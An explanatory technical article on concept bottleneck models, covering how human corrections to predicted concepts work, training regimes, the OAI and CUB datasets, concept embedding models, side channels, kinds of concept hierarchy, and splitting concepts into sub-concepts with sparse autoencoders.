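# Concept hierarchies and human corrections in concept bottleneck models

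## How a concept bottleneck model works and what a correction does

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine learning model that first predicts a set of concepts, which are named properties that people understand, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". It then predicts the answer from those concepts. A radiologist who grades arthritis with such a model can see which concepts it used to predict a grade. If the model predicts a bone spur and she can tell that it is only an artefact of the image, she changes that one value and the model recomputes the grade. An ordinary network predicts the grade directly from pixels, so it has no comparable value for her to change.

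Around 2009, before concept bottleneck models had that name, researchers used named attributes to recognise faces and animals, until end-to-end neural networks overtook those systems in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with deep networks, and most later work starts from that version. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers up to 2025, 50 of them from that year.

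### The two parts, and what an intervention is

The concept encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ into $k$ concept values, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The label predictor $f$ turns those values into the answer, so the whole model is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The encoder is usually a large pretrained image network, while the label predictor is usually small, often a single linear layer whose weights a person can read. To convert an existing network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to exactly $k$ units and add a loss that trains each unit to match its concept label. The training examples need concept labels, but after training the model predicts the concept values itself.

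The design assumes that once the concepts are fixed, the input holds no more information about the label, which Knab and colleagues write as $y \perp x \mid c$. A concept set that breaks this assumption is incomplete, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that most are in practice. A model with an incomplete set either loses accuracy or gets the missing information another way, such as through concept leakage, where a predicted concept carries more information about the label, or about other concepts, than its true value does.

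A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value with another value and recomputes the label, leaving $f$ and $g$ unchanged. It changes a number inside the model and does not imply anything about cause and effect in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Replacing a wrong value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis.

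In most published experiments, the corrected value comes from the dataset's labels. This is a simulated intervention, as opposed to a human intervention, in which a person chooses and makes the correction. All the results on corrections in this section come from simulated interventions.

### One correction worked by hand

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, mention a black bird with a black beak that a model might reclassify from crow to raven once its size changes from medium to large. Some invented numbers make the case concrete. Take three concepts with values between 0 and 1, and a linear label predictor with these scores:

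- crow = black wings + 2 × medium-sized − large
- raven = black wings − 2 × medium-sized + large

The photograph shows a raven, but the concept encoder assigns 0.7 to "medium-sized" and 0.3 to "large". A softmax over the two scores gives the probabilities in the last column.

| Values in use | Black wings | Medium-sized | Large | Crow score | Raven score | Probability of raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
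| As predicted | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 10% |
| "Black wings" set to 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 10% |
| "Large" set to 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 31% |
| "Large" set to 1, "medium-sized" to 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 88% |

With a linear label predictor, a correction changes each species' score by the weight times the change in the concept's value, so one can calculate the effect in advance. Correcting "black wings" makes that value accurate but doesn't help tell the two species apart, because both have black wings and both scores rise by 0.1. Correcting "large" helps, but the model still predicts crow because "medium-sized" stays at 0.7, even though no bird is both large and medium-sized.

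That last failure occurs because a standard CBM treats the concepts as independent of each other given the image, so correcting one provides no information about the rest (*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026). The common workaround, from Koh and colleagues, is to correct mutually exclusive concepts as a group. When a person names the wing colour, for example, the correction sets the values for red, black, brown and every other wing colour at once.

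### Three ways to train

The training data are triples of input, concept labels and answer, $(x_i, c_i, y_i)$. $L_Y$ is the loss on the answer, and $L_C$ is the loss on the concepts, summed over all $k$ concepts. Koh and colleagues defined three training regimes, whose names are still used.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, with the label predictor learning from the true concepts:

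$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$$

Sequential training fits the same encoder, freezes it, and trains the label predictor on what the encoder puts out:

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{g}(x_i), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(\hat{c}_i), y_i)$$

Joint training fits both parts at once, with a weight $\lambda > 0$ on the concepts:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \big[ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x_i), c_i) \big]$$

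The joint model approaches an ordinary network that does not use the concepts as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and the sequential model as $\lambda$ grows very large.

The choice of training method matters for corrections because it determines which kind of concept values the label predictor is trained on. An independently trained label predictor learns from true values but receives noisy, predicted ones in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives this mismatch as a reason for its weaker accuracy. When somebody corrects the concepts, the predictor again receives the kind of input it was trained on. In sequential and joint models, the label predictor is trained on the encoder's output, so corrected values differ from its training input. In joint training, the label loss can also change the concepts themselves.

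### How a model represents a concept, and how to overwrite it

The raven example used probabilities, which are the easiest case. Espinosa Zarlenga describes all the common designs with one scheme. The encoder gives each concept a representation, a scoring function $s$ turns the representation into a probability, and an intervention to value $v$ sets the representation to $s^{-1}(v)$ when $s$ has an inverse.

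| Representation | What the label predictor receives | How to set a concept to "present" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (also "soft", "fuzzy" or "sigmoidal") | A number between 0 and 1 | Write 1 |
| Unbounded score (logit) | Any real number | Write a high score typical of that concept |
| Hard | Exactly 0 or 1 | Write 1 |
| Embedding | A vector | Switch to the concept's "present" vector |
| Hybrid | Any of these, plus unnamed values | As above; the unnamed values stay put |

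Corrections are harder to define when the model uses unbounded scores. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that CBMs make interventions feasible by defining the predicted concept as the sigmoid of one score, so each probability corresponds to a single score. But the score for a probability of exactly 1 is infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced the score with the 95th percentile of that concept's training-set scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent", a rule they called ad hoc. Six years later, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) still used the same percentiles in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, but applied them to predicted probabilities and converted the result back to a score.

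This rule can fail for rare concepts, so a builder should check it on them. If fewer than 5% of the training images have the concept and the encoder is accurate, the 95th percentile falls among images that lack it. Correcting the concept to "present" then gives it a score typical of images where it is absent. In the bird dataset described below, the rarest concepts occur in 10 of 200 species, or 5%, which is right at the threshold.

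Hard values avoid the problem entirely but reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on how much the concepts cover. In tests by Marcou and colleagues with all 112 bird concepts, a hard CBM identified the species correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a model with embeddings and 68.6% for an ordinary network. With only 22 of the concepts, the hard CBM's accuracy fell to 47.9% and the embedding model's to 64.8%.

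### The two standard datasets

Most evidence in this field comes from two datasets, and what a simulated intervention can show depends on how their makers and users produced the concept labels.

The first is a set of knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of people who had or were at high risk of knee arthritis. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients and put each patient in only one of the training, validation and test sets. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's measure of severity. The concepts are ten graded findings, such as bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space, each at a particular place in the knee. Each x-ray has its own concept values, so two knees with the same grade can have different values.

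Some of these labels are assumed rather than read. The study assessed findings other than joint-space narrowing only in participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and the processed dataset has an assumed value of zero for everyone else. This makes the lowest two grades nearly indistinguishable by concepts, so Koh and colleagues merged them, giving a scale from 0 to 3. Two radiologists read the grade and the joint-space narrowing, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, while a single reader supplied the other concepts.

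The second dataset is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), with 11,788 photographs of 200 species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the official split as 5,994 training and 5,794 test images. For each photograph, one crowdworker who was not a birding expert marked 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Workers disagreed over near-synonyms, such as whether a belly was red or rufous, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, every crow received that label. They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than 10 species, which left 112 concepts in 28 groups.

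After the vote, all photographs of a species have the same concept labels. The labels can therefore give a leg colour when the legs are out of the frame, or mark a plainly visible feature as absent, for instance in a female whose plumage differs from that in most photographs of her species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the per-species labels with the original per-photograph ones. The two agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs, and on only about 84% when the comparison is limited to annotations that workers marked as certain. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker saw a feature that the species label marks as absent.

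The vote also changes how much the concepts reveal about the species. Marcou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the true per-species concepts, and it reached 100% accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-photograph labels for the same 112 concepts, and the best reached 37.5%. They stress that this figure is a reference point rather than an upper limit, because per-photograph labels are noisy, but the gap is still large. A simulated intervention that writes in all 112 per-species values therefore gives the label predictor enough information to identify the species. When accuracy on CUB climbs towards 100% as more concepts are corrected, a good part of the increase comes from the vote.

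Koh and colleagues saw part of this problem and used CUB's visibility records to avoid correcting parts that a photograph does not show. In the main text, they describe leaving the predicted value unchanged in that case, but in the appendix they describe setting the concept to 0. Anyone who reproduces the experiment has to choose one, and the two methods may give different curves.

### What Koh and colleagues found in 2020

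The main finding at the time was that the bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly. The table shows the errors before any correction; x-ray errors are root mean square errors on the 0–3 scale.

| Training | X-rays (OAI), error in grade | Birds (CUB), wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

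On x-rays the CBMs were slightly better than the ordinary network, and the sequential CBM matched it with about a quarter of the data. On birds the CBMs were worse, though the joint model closed most of the gap. These results are now out of date. Marcou and colleagues' ordinary network does no better than their CBMs on the full set of bird concepts.

Koh and colleagues' simulated interventions still shape the field. On x-rays, they ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one helped on validation data, then corrected them in that fixed order. Two corrections reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. As the training regimes would suggest, the independent model was a little worse than the other two with no corrections and the best of the three with all ten. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports an error of 0.16 for an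 independently trained label predictor that receives all ten true values, compared with 0.44 for the same kind of model with predicted values.

So most of the remaining error on x-rays comes from predicting the concepts, and corrections could reduce it a lot. Koh and colleagues suggested that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, since most of the corrected values came from a single reader. They added that only careful studies with people could confirm this.

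In one side experiment, they trained a joint x-ray model with $\lambda = 0.01$, so that the label loss dominated, and correcting its concepts made the predicted grade slightly worse. They had selected the same $\lambda$ for birds, so a value that is safe on one task may not be safe on another. In a second experiment, they replaced the three-layer label predictor with a linear one. Accuracy before correction hardly changed, but corrections helped less, and they had no explanation for this. A linear label predictor is the usual choice for readability, but this result suggests that it can make corrections less effective.

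On the bird data, they corrected whole groups of concepts in random order and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. The independent model again responded best. They suspected that the percentile rule was hurting the joint model, so they retrained it with a label predictor that received probabilities instead of scores. Its error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but it responded better to corrections, which now only required setting a probability to 0 or 1. Neither label accuracy nor concept accuracy would have predicted these differences, so anyone who wants a model to respond well to corrections has to test that directly.

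### Concept embedding models and random interventions

A single number per concept leaves little room when the concept set is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues responded with the concept embedding model (CEM), which gives each concept a vector. For concept $i$ the network computes two vectors from the image: $\hat{c}_i^+$ for the case that the concept is present and $\hat{c}_i^-$ for the case that it is absent. A small scoring layer, shared by all concepts, looks at both and outputs the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture

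$$\hat{c}_i = (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^- + \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^+$$

for every concept, all joined end to end. With 112 bird concepts and vectors of length 16, that makes 1,792 numbers.

An intervention changes only $\hat{p}_i$. Suppose the model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.1 and an expert knows that the wings are black. Before the correction, the label predictor receives $0.1\,\hat{c}_i^+ + 0.9\,\hat{c}_i^-$. Setting $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 replaces this with $\hat{c}_i^+$ alone, with no need for a percentile rule. The replacement vector is still computed from the photograph, so the label predictor can receive different vectors for two birds with the same corrected concept.

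A model trained only on mixtures has little practice with pure vectors, and this is where random interventions during training come in. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the method RandInt. At each training step, each concept has a probability $p_{\text{int}}$ of having its predicted $\hat{p}_i$ replaced by the true label $c_i$:

$$\hat{c}_i = \begin{cases} c_i\, \hat{c}_i^+ + (1 - c_i)\, \hat{c}_i^- & \text{with probability } p_{\text{int}} \\ \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^+ + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^- & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

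When the replacement happens, the label loss can adjust only the vector that matches the truth, which makes the "present" and "absent" vectors differ more in meaning. They chose $p_{\text{int}} = 0.25$, where the improvement in the model's response to corrections levelled off and accuracy without corrections had fallen only slightly.

Before any correction, the CEM got 77.1% of bird species right, compared with 73.0% for a CBM with probabilities and 67.1% for one with hard values. The second image task used faces from the CelebA dataset, divided into 256 classes defined by eight attributes, but deliberately provided only six of those attributes as concepts. On this task, the CEM reached 30.6% accuracy, an ordinary network 26.8% and the CBM with probabilities 25.1%.

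The results of simulated interventions are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. On faces, the CEM gained far more from corrections than any CBM with a single number per concept. On birds, where the concepts are complete, the appendix shows that CBMs with probabilities tended to respond better than the CEM to correct values, except for the sequentially trained one. When the simulated corrections were wrong, a few errors reduced the CEM's performance only slightly, while the simpler models' performance dropped quickly. The case for embeddings is therefore strongest when the concept set is incomplete or the people making corrections make mistakes.

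RandInt does not work as well in ordinary CBMs. They represent each concept with one number, so there is no second vector to improve, and the method acts more like dropout, training the label predictor to rely less on any single concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found small gains on birds and worse results on the faces. They expect a CBM with complete concepts to behave like an independently trained one as $p_{\text{int}}$ approaches 1, which fits the 2020 results.

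### Hybrid models and the side channel

A blunter way to handle an incomplete concept set is to let some information bypass the concepts. A hybrid model does this with a label predictor of the form $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$, where $\psi(x)$ is a side channel, a set of extra values with no names and no concept labels. Koh and colleagues warned against side channels in 2020 because they prevent clean interventions on a single concept. When someone corrects a concept, the side channel may still pass its own version of that concept to the label predictor.

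The extra values are meant to capture what the named concepts miss, leaving the named concepts free of unrelated information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested this on artificial data with three independent concepts. Two were labelled, and the model had one spare unit for the third. The spare unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes held information about the two labelled ones.

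A side channel can make corrections much less effective. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built a hybrid with as many values as their CEM. It was accurate without corrections, but simulated corrections barely changed its accuracy, and after several of them it was less accurate than even the plain CBMs. The size of the side channel also matters. When Marcou and colleagues corrected concepts in a model with 20 unnamed values, accuracy rose. With 500, it stayed almost flat unless training had included a loss on the label prediction made with all concepts corrected.

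A milder variant adds the side channel last. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), the builder fits the concepts and the label predictor, freezes both so that the weights on the concepts can't change, and then trains a linear correction term on the network's internal features. The builder can later remove this term to see how well the concepts do alone. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that adding the term improves accuracy slightly but doesn't significantly change how steeply accuracy rises with human corrections.

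*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) defines the Sidechannel Independence Score as the share of inputs on which the prediction stays the same when the side channel is dropped. With 1,000 independent test examples, the paper's bound puts the chance that the measured share is off by 0.05 or more at about 1.3% at most. But the score only compares predictions made before anyone corrects a concept. A side channel that repeats what the concepts imply gets a perfect score, yet it can keep repeating the old answer after a person changes the concepts. Repeating the comparison with corrected values would detect this problem.

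## Choosing the concepts and the kind of hierarchy

Koh and colleagues used concepts that came with their datasets, but most model builders have to choose their own. Knab and colleagues divide this work into two parts, choosing and defining the concepts and getting the model to detect them. They say the set must be sufficient for the task yet small enough for people to inspect. These demands conflict when a hard task needs hundreds of concepts, as some may. A concept hierarchy is one way to keep a long list usable.

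### Where the concepts come from

Expert annotation is the most dependable source of concepts. An expert defines each concept and people label it in every training example, so a corrected value means the same thing as the values in the training data. The drawback is the amount of labelling, which is about 670,000 yes-or-no judgements for the 112 concepts and 5,994 training photographs in CUB.

A cheaper method is to ask a language model which features distinguish the classes. A vision-language model, a network trained to match images with text, then scores every image for every feature, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Both steps can fail. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) say in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* that language models sometimes propose concepts that are irrelevant or that no photograph could show. Zhao, Huang and colleagues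 add in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concepts are often redundant and poorly tied to what is visible.

Debole and colleagues tested the scoring step separately. They gave three designs of this kind the experts' concept list and compared the results with expert labels on three datasets. On some tasks the machine-made labels differed noticeably from the experts', and the models often predicted the right answer from poor concepts.

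High label accuracy is therefore weak evidence that concepts mean what their names suggest. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) report results on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles. A CBM reached 90.9% accuracy with 60 concepts from a language model and 89.2% with random dictionary phrases in their place. Each concept score is a projection of the same image vector, so given enough phrases on any subject, a linear label predictor can recover most of the vector's information about the class. The gap was wider on the bird data, where accuracy was 65.1% with the language model's concepts and 52.2% with random phrases.

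Concepts can also come from a trained network. The builder searches the network's internal vectors for recurring patterns, treats each pattern as a concept and names it afterwards. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, use this method to split labelled concepts into unlabelled sub-concepts. When they asked 20 people whether an image showed the sub-concept that the method had assigned to it, 55% of the answers were yes, compared with 1% for random images. Someone correcting such a concept would therefore often understand it differently from the way the model uses it.

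If people are going to correct the model, an expert should at least define the concepts. A language model can draft the list, and the expert can remove any that can't be seen in an image. Comparing the detector's output with a hand-labelled sample will show how often it is wrong.

The builder should also check that the model can learn each concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained simple classifiers on features from a pretrained network and found CUB's concepts much harder to learn than its species. The median score was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. Their measure exaggerates the gap because it scores every concept as if it were as rare as a single species, which lowers the scores for common concepts. They advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the label, which is still sound advice. For example,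 a model that recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs probably isn't relying on bathtubs to recognise bathrooms.

### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested 125 crowdworkers to see how many concepts people can handle. Three groups marked which concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present in photographs of scenes, and their marks determined the scores of four candidate classes. This task is close to correcting a CBM. The last column of the table comes from a separate question, in which participants chose between explanations of different lengths after seeing how accurate each was.

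| Concepts | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognised | Model's output predicted correctly | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% | 28% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% | 33% |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% | 21% |

With 32 concepts, people spent longer on each image but less time on each concept, and they missed more than 40% of the concepts that were present. Simulated interventions don't include these misses. The concepts also gave people little advantage over example images in predicting the model's output. A fourth group, which saw example images instead of concepts, predicted 60.0% of outputs correctly and took 11.6 seconds per image.

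Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 6% of their participants preferred 64 concepts, and they recommend staying under 32. The usual CUB model has 112. The participants knew little about machine learning, and a radiologist might tolerate a longer list. But the limit applies to the concepts a person sees at once, so a hierarchy can contain more concepts if it doesn't show them all together.

### What each kind of hierarchy implies for a correction

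Papers use "hierarchy" for several relations, and the right response to a correction depends on which one the builder means.

The most familiar kind of hierarchy places specific concepts (children) under general ones (parents), such as "contains onions" under "contains vegetables". If a child is present, so is its parent, so no child should have a higher probability than its parent. This is easy to check on a trained model. Marking onions as present should also set vegetables to present, and marking vegetables as absent should set every specific vegetable to absent. Marking vegetables as present doesn't determine which ones the dish contains, and marking onions as absent doesn't determine whether it contains other vegetables.

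Some models make stronger assumptions. Hill and colleagues' hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM) assumes that a parent is present only if one of its listed children is. When a person marks one child as present, the model also sets its siblings to absent. If a pan contains both onions and carrots, marking onions as present wrongly sets carrots to absent.

Other hierarchies go from the whole image to its regions, as in the two-level design of *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos). If one region of an x-ray shows a bone spur, so does the whole x-ray, and if the whole x-ray shows none, no region does. Marking a spur as present in a region should therefore mark it as present in the whole image. Removing it from a region should change the value for the whole image only if no other region has one. This rule works for things with a location, but a concept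 like "indoors" can be true of a photograph even if no single patch shows it.

In a class tree, the nodes are groups of classes, and each fork has its own concepts. Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Model first separates animals from vehicles and then narrows down the animals. Each class lies on exactly one path, and apart from a learned adjustment, its probability is the product of the probabilities along that path. If "animal" gets 0.9, "domesticated" 0.8 and "cat" 0.7, the result is about 0.50. If a correction at the first fork then lowers "animal" to 0.3, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.17, and every other animal's probability also falls to a third of its earlier value. The concepts at other forks keep their values because the tree groups classes and doesn't specify how concepts affect each other.

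In a group of mutually exclusive values, such as the possible colours of a wing, exactly one value is true. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) enforces this with a softmax over each group, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Marking a colour as present should set the others to 0, and marking it as absent should divide its probability among the others in proportion to their own. For example, if black has 0.6, brown 0.3 and grey 0.1, ruling out black gives brown 0.75 and grey 0.25.

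This rule fails for a magpie, whose wings are black and white. It also fails when the true value isn't on the list. The usual CUB concepts leave out rare attributes, so a bird with a rare wing colour may have no true value in its group. A softmax still divides a probability of 1 among the wrong values. Adding a value for "other or not visible" solves this.

### Nested sets and the Matryoshka model

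A hierarchy can also rank concepts by usefulness, so that a person can stop after the first few. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the ranking before training, one concept at a time. At step $t$ they choose

$$c_t = \arg\max_{c_i \notin S_{t-1}} \Big( I(c_i; y) - \frac{1}{|S_{t-1}|} \sum_{c_j \in S_{t-1}} I(c_i; c_j) \Big)$$

where $S_{t-1}$ is the set of concepts already chosen and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours concepts that reveal the label, and the second penalises overlap with earlier choices. Once "red breast" is on the list, for example, "red chest" adds almost nothing, and beak shape is a better next choice.

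One encoder then serves several linear label predictors. The first receives the top 8 concepts, the next receives the top 16, and so on up to the full list. The training loss is the sum of all the predictors' label losses and the usual concept loss. The only rule is that each set contains the smaller ones, so correcting one concept doesn't imply a value for any other. Correcting the twentieth concept affects only the predictors that use 24 or more concepts.

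The table shows label accuracy before any correction, on CUB and on LAD, an image dataset with 256 labelled attributes.

| Concepts used | Birds (CUB) | LAD |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.9% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 63.2% | 14.6% |
| 32 | 71.8% | 35.4% |
| 64 | 73.2% | 67.3% |
| All (112 or 256) | 73.2% | 97.9% |

Using only 32 concepts lowers accuracy by just 1.4 percentage points on birds but by more than 60 on LAD, so a builder should measure the loss before committing to a short list. The training method also matters. A separate model trained jointly on just the top 16 bird concepts reached 65.8%, slightly better than the shared model's 63.2%. A Matryoshka model trained sequentially reached 72.1% with the same 16.

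In simulated interventions on CUB, setting the top 16 concepts to their labels gave 88.7% accuracy, and setting the top 32 gave 98.5%. These figures are inflated because the concepts are labelled per species. More usefully, the predictor that used only the corrected concepts was about 6 points more accurate than the full predictor, which received the same corrections along with uncorrected values for the other concepts.

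Chen and colleagues also claim that the ranking reduces the expected number of corrections from linear in the number of concepts $K$ to logarithmic, but their own data don't support this. The proof assumes that each set is $r$ times as large as the one before, and that the probability of having to continue to a given level shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ per level. The expected cost is then proportional to

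$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} (r\gamma)^{i-1}$$

where $L$ is the number of levels. The cost is logarithmic in $K$ only when $\gamma = 1/r$. For larger $\gamma$ it grows as $K^{1+\log_r \gamma}$. On birds they estimated $\gamma$ at 0.96, with a loose fit ($R^2 = 0.48$). If the sets double in size, the cost grows roughly as $K^{0.95}$, which is almost linear. If the estimate refers to single concepts instead of levels, it implies about 27 corrections for an average misclassified bird.

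On the CelebA faces, Chen and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy after three simulated corrections. But the first correction probably gives the model the answer, because the task's label is "attractive" and "attractive" is also first in their published concept ranking. Their ranking for birds lists spoon-shaped bills with a mutual information of 0.68, which is possible only if between 41% and 59% of the images show such a bill. Very few of the species in CUB have one, so the concept names have probably become misaligned with the data. Simulated corrections don't depend on the names, but a person making corrections would be misled.

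### What a hierarchy gains and what it costs

With a hierarchy, an explanation can be as general or specific as the question requires. Someone checking whether a dish is vegetarian needs to see "contains meat", while someone with an onion allergy needs to see whether it contains onions. A hierarchy can also reduce the number of concepts behind each prediction. On CUB, Wang and Paschke's tree used an average of 109 concepts per class, compared with 358 for a flat model, with about the same accuracy. But 109 is still far more than people want to read. Hill and colleagues leave open whether finer correction options make the user's work easier or harder.

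Explicit relations can also limit concept leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested this on pictures of clothing, with eight concepts whose true values allow at most 60% accuracy. With only parent-child links between concepts, their model reached 90.3%, so about 30 points came from leaked information. Making the values mutually exclusive reduced accuracy to 67.6%. Allowing each class to use only its own concepts reduced it to about 57%, below the 60% limit.

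The first drawback is the extra labelling, because every child concept needs its own labels. If the children cover everything the parent includes, it is best to label only the children, since the parent's labels follow from theirs. Labels for the parent alone don't show which child is present.

Errors also spread down a hierarchy. If a path through a class tree has three forks, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole path is right about 86% of the time. Wang and Paschke found that with a fixed number of concepts, deeper trees were less accurate, partly because each fork had fewer concepts. In a general-to-specific hierarchy, a wrong prediction of "no vegetables" can suppress a correct prediction of "onions".

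The hardest problem is that many relations aren't strict. In a model that predicts smiling, Kalampalikis and colleagues link "high cheekbones" to "narrow eyes", and the model can pass a correction along such a link. These features only tend to appear together in photographs, so the value passed on is a guess, whereas "onions" implies "vegetables" by definition. A builder should record which links are definitions and let only those overwrite other values. A looser link can adjust a probability, as long as it never changes a value a person has set.

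The choice of hierarchy depends mainly on what the user has to do, and a model can combine several kinds.

| Kind of hierarchy | Suitable use | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| General to specific | Users ask questions at different levels of detail, or know the category but not the exact type | Children that don't clearly belong under one parent |
| Whole image to region | Users need to check where a finding is, as on an x-ray | Properties of the whole scene, such as "indoors" |
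| Class tree | There are many classes, and users want to follow how the model narrows them down | Classes with no natural grouping, or too few concepts for every fork |
| Mutually exclusive values | Attributes with one true value, such as size | Mixed colours, or lists with missing values |
| Nested sets by usefulness | Users have time to check only a few concepts | Tasks like LAD, where accuracy depends on a long list |

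## Splitting labelled concepts into sub-concepts

Hill and colleagues try to avoid the extra labelling that sub-concepts need. Their method, Concept Splitting, finds patterns for sub-concepts such as onions or carrots in the vectors of a model trained on "contains vegetables", and turns each pattern into a new set of labels. The builder then trains a HiCEM, Hill and colleagues' hierarchical model, on both the parent concepts and the new sub-concepts.

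Hill and colleagues tested corrections only in simulation. The 20 people in their study judged the names and images of sub-concepts.

### Why the vectors contain sub-concepts

Concept Splitting can only work if the model's representation of a parent concept also holds information about its sub-concepts. The method therefore starts from a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept with vectors of 16 numbers.

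MNIST-ADD, the simplest of the test datasets, shows how much extra information these vectors can hold. Each example has two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the label is their sum. The model gets only two concepts, one for each digit, indicating whether it is greater than 3. Someone who knew only the true values of these concepts could correctly guess the sum for at most 13 of the 49 possible digit pairs, or about 27%. A plain CBM reached 23% accuracy, while the CEM reached 92%, so its two vectors must carry most of the information about which digits are in the image.

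This is concept leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) argue that it is built into CEMs and is the main source of their accuracy. Concept Splitting turns parts of the leaked information into named concepts.

### Concept Splitting step by step

The builder first trains a CEM on the labelled concepts and runs it on every training image, storing each concept's vector and predicted probability. For each concept to split, the builder separates its vectors into two sets, one from images where the probability is above 0.5 and one from the rest. The "present" part of the CEM's mixture has more weight in the first set, and the "absent" part has more weight in the second.

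The "present" set gives positive sub-concepts, which occur only when the parent concept is present, and the "absent" set gives negative sub-concepts, which occur only when the parent is absent. For "the first digit is greater than 3", the positive sub-concepts should be the digits 4, 5 and 6, and the negative ones the digits 0 to 3.

Next, the builder trains a sparse autoencoder on each set. This is a small network that describes a vector as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list, and then rebuilds the vector from that description. The directions are called features. Because only a few can be active at once, researchers hope that each will correspond to something recognisable. Hill and colleagues use the design that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, developed for language models. For an input vector $e$, the feature activations $a$ and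 the rebuilt vector $\hat{e}$ are

$$a = \text{BatchTopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, e + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{e} = a\, W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training mainly reduces the squared difference between $e$ and $\hat{e}$. In a batch of $n$ vectors, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The number of active features can therefore vary between images, with an average of $k$ per image.

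After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within a batch, so an input's activations don't depend on what else is in the batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The threshold is the smallest activation that BatchTopK kept in a batch, averaged over several batches.

Each feature is a candidate sub-concept. Images that activate it get the label "present", and all others get "absent", including every image in the other set. A person can look at the training images that activate the feature most strongly to work out what it means and name it.

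Hill and colleagues automated the naming of sub-concepts for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They used CLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and words as comparable vectors. For each sub-concept, they trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of images with the sub-concept from those of images without it. They applied the classifier to the vectors of 20,000 common English words and named the sub-concept after the highest-scoring word.

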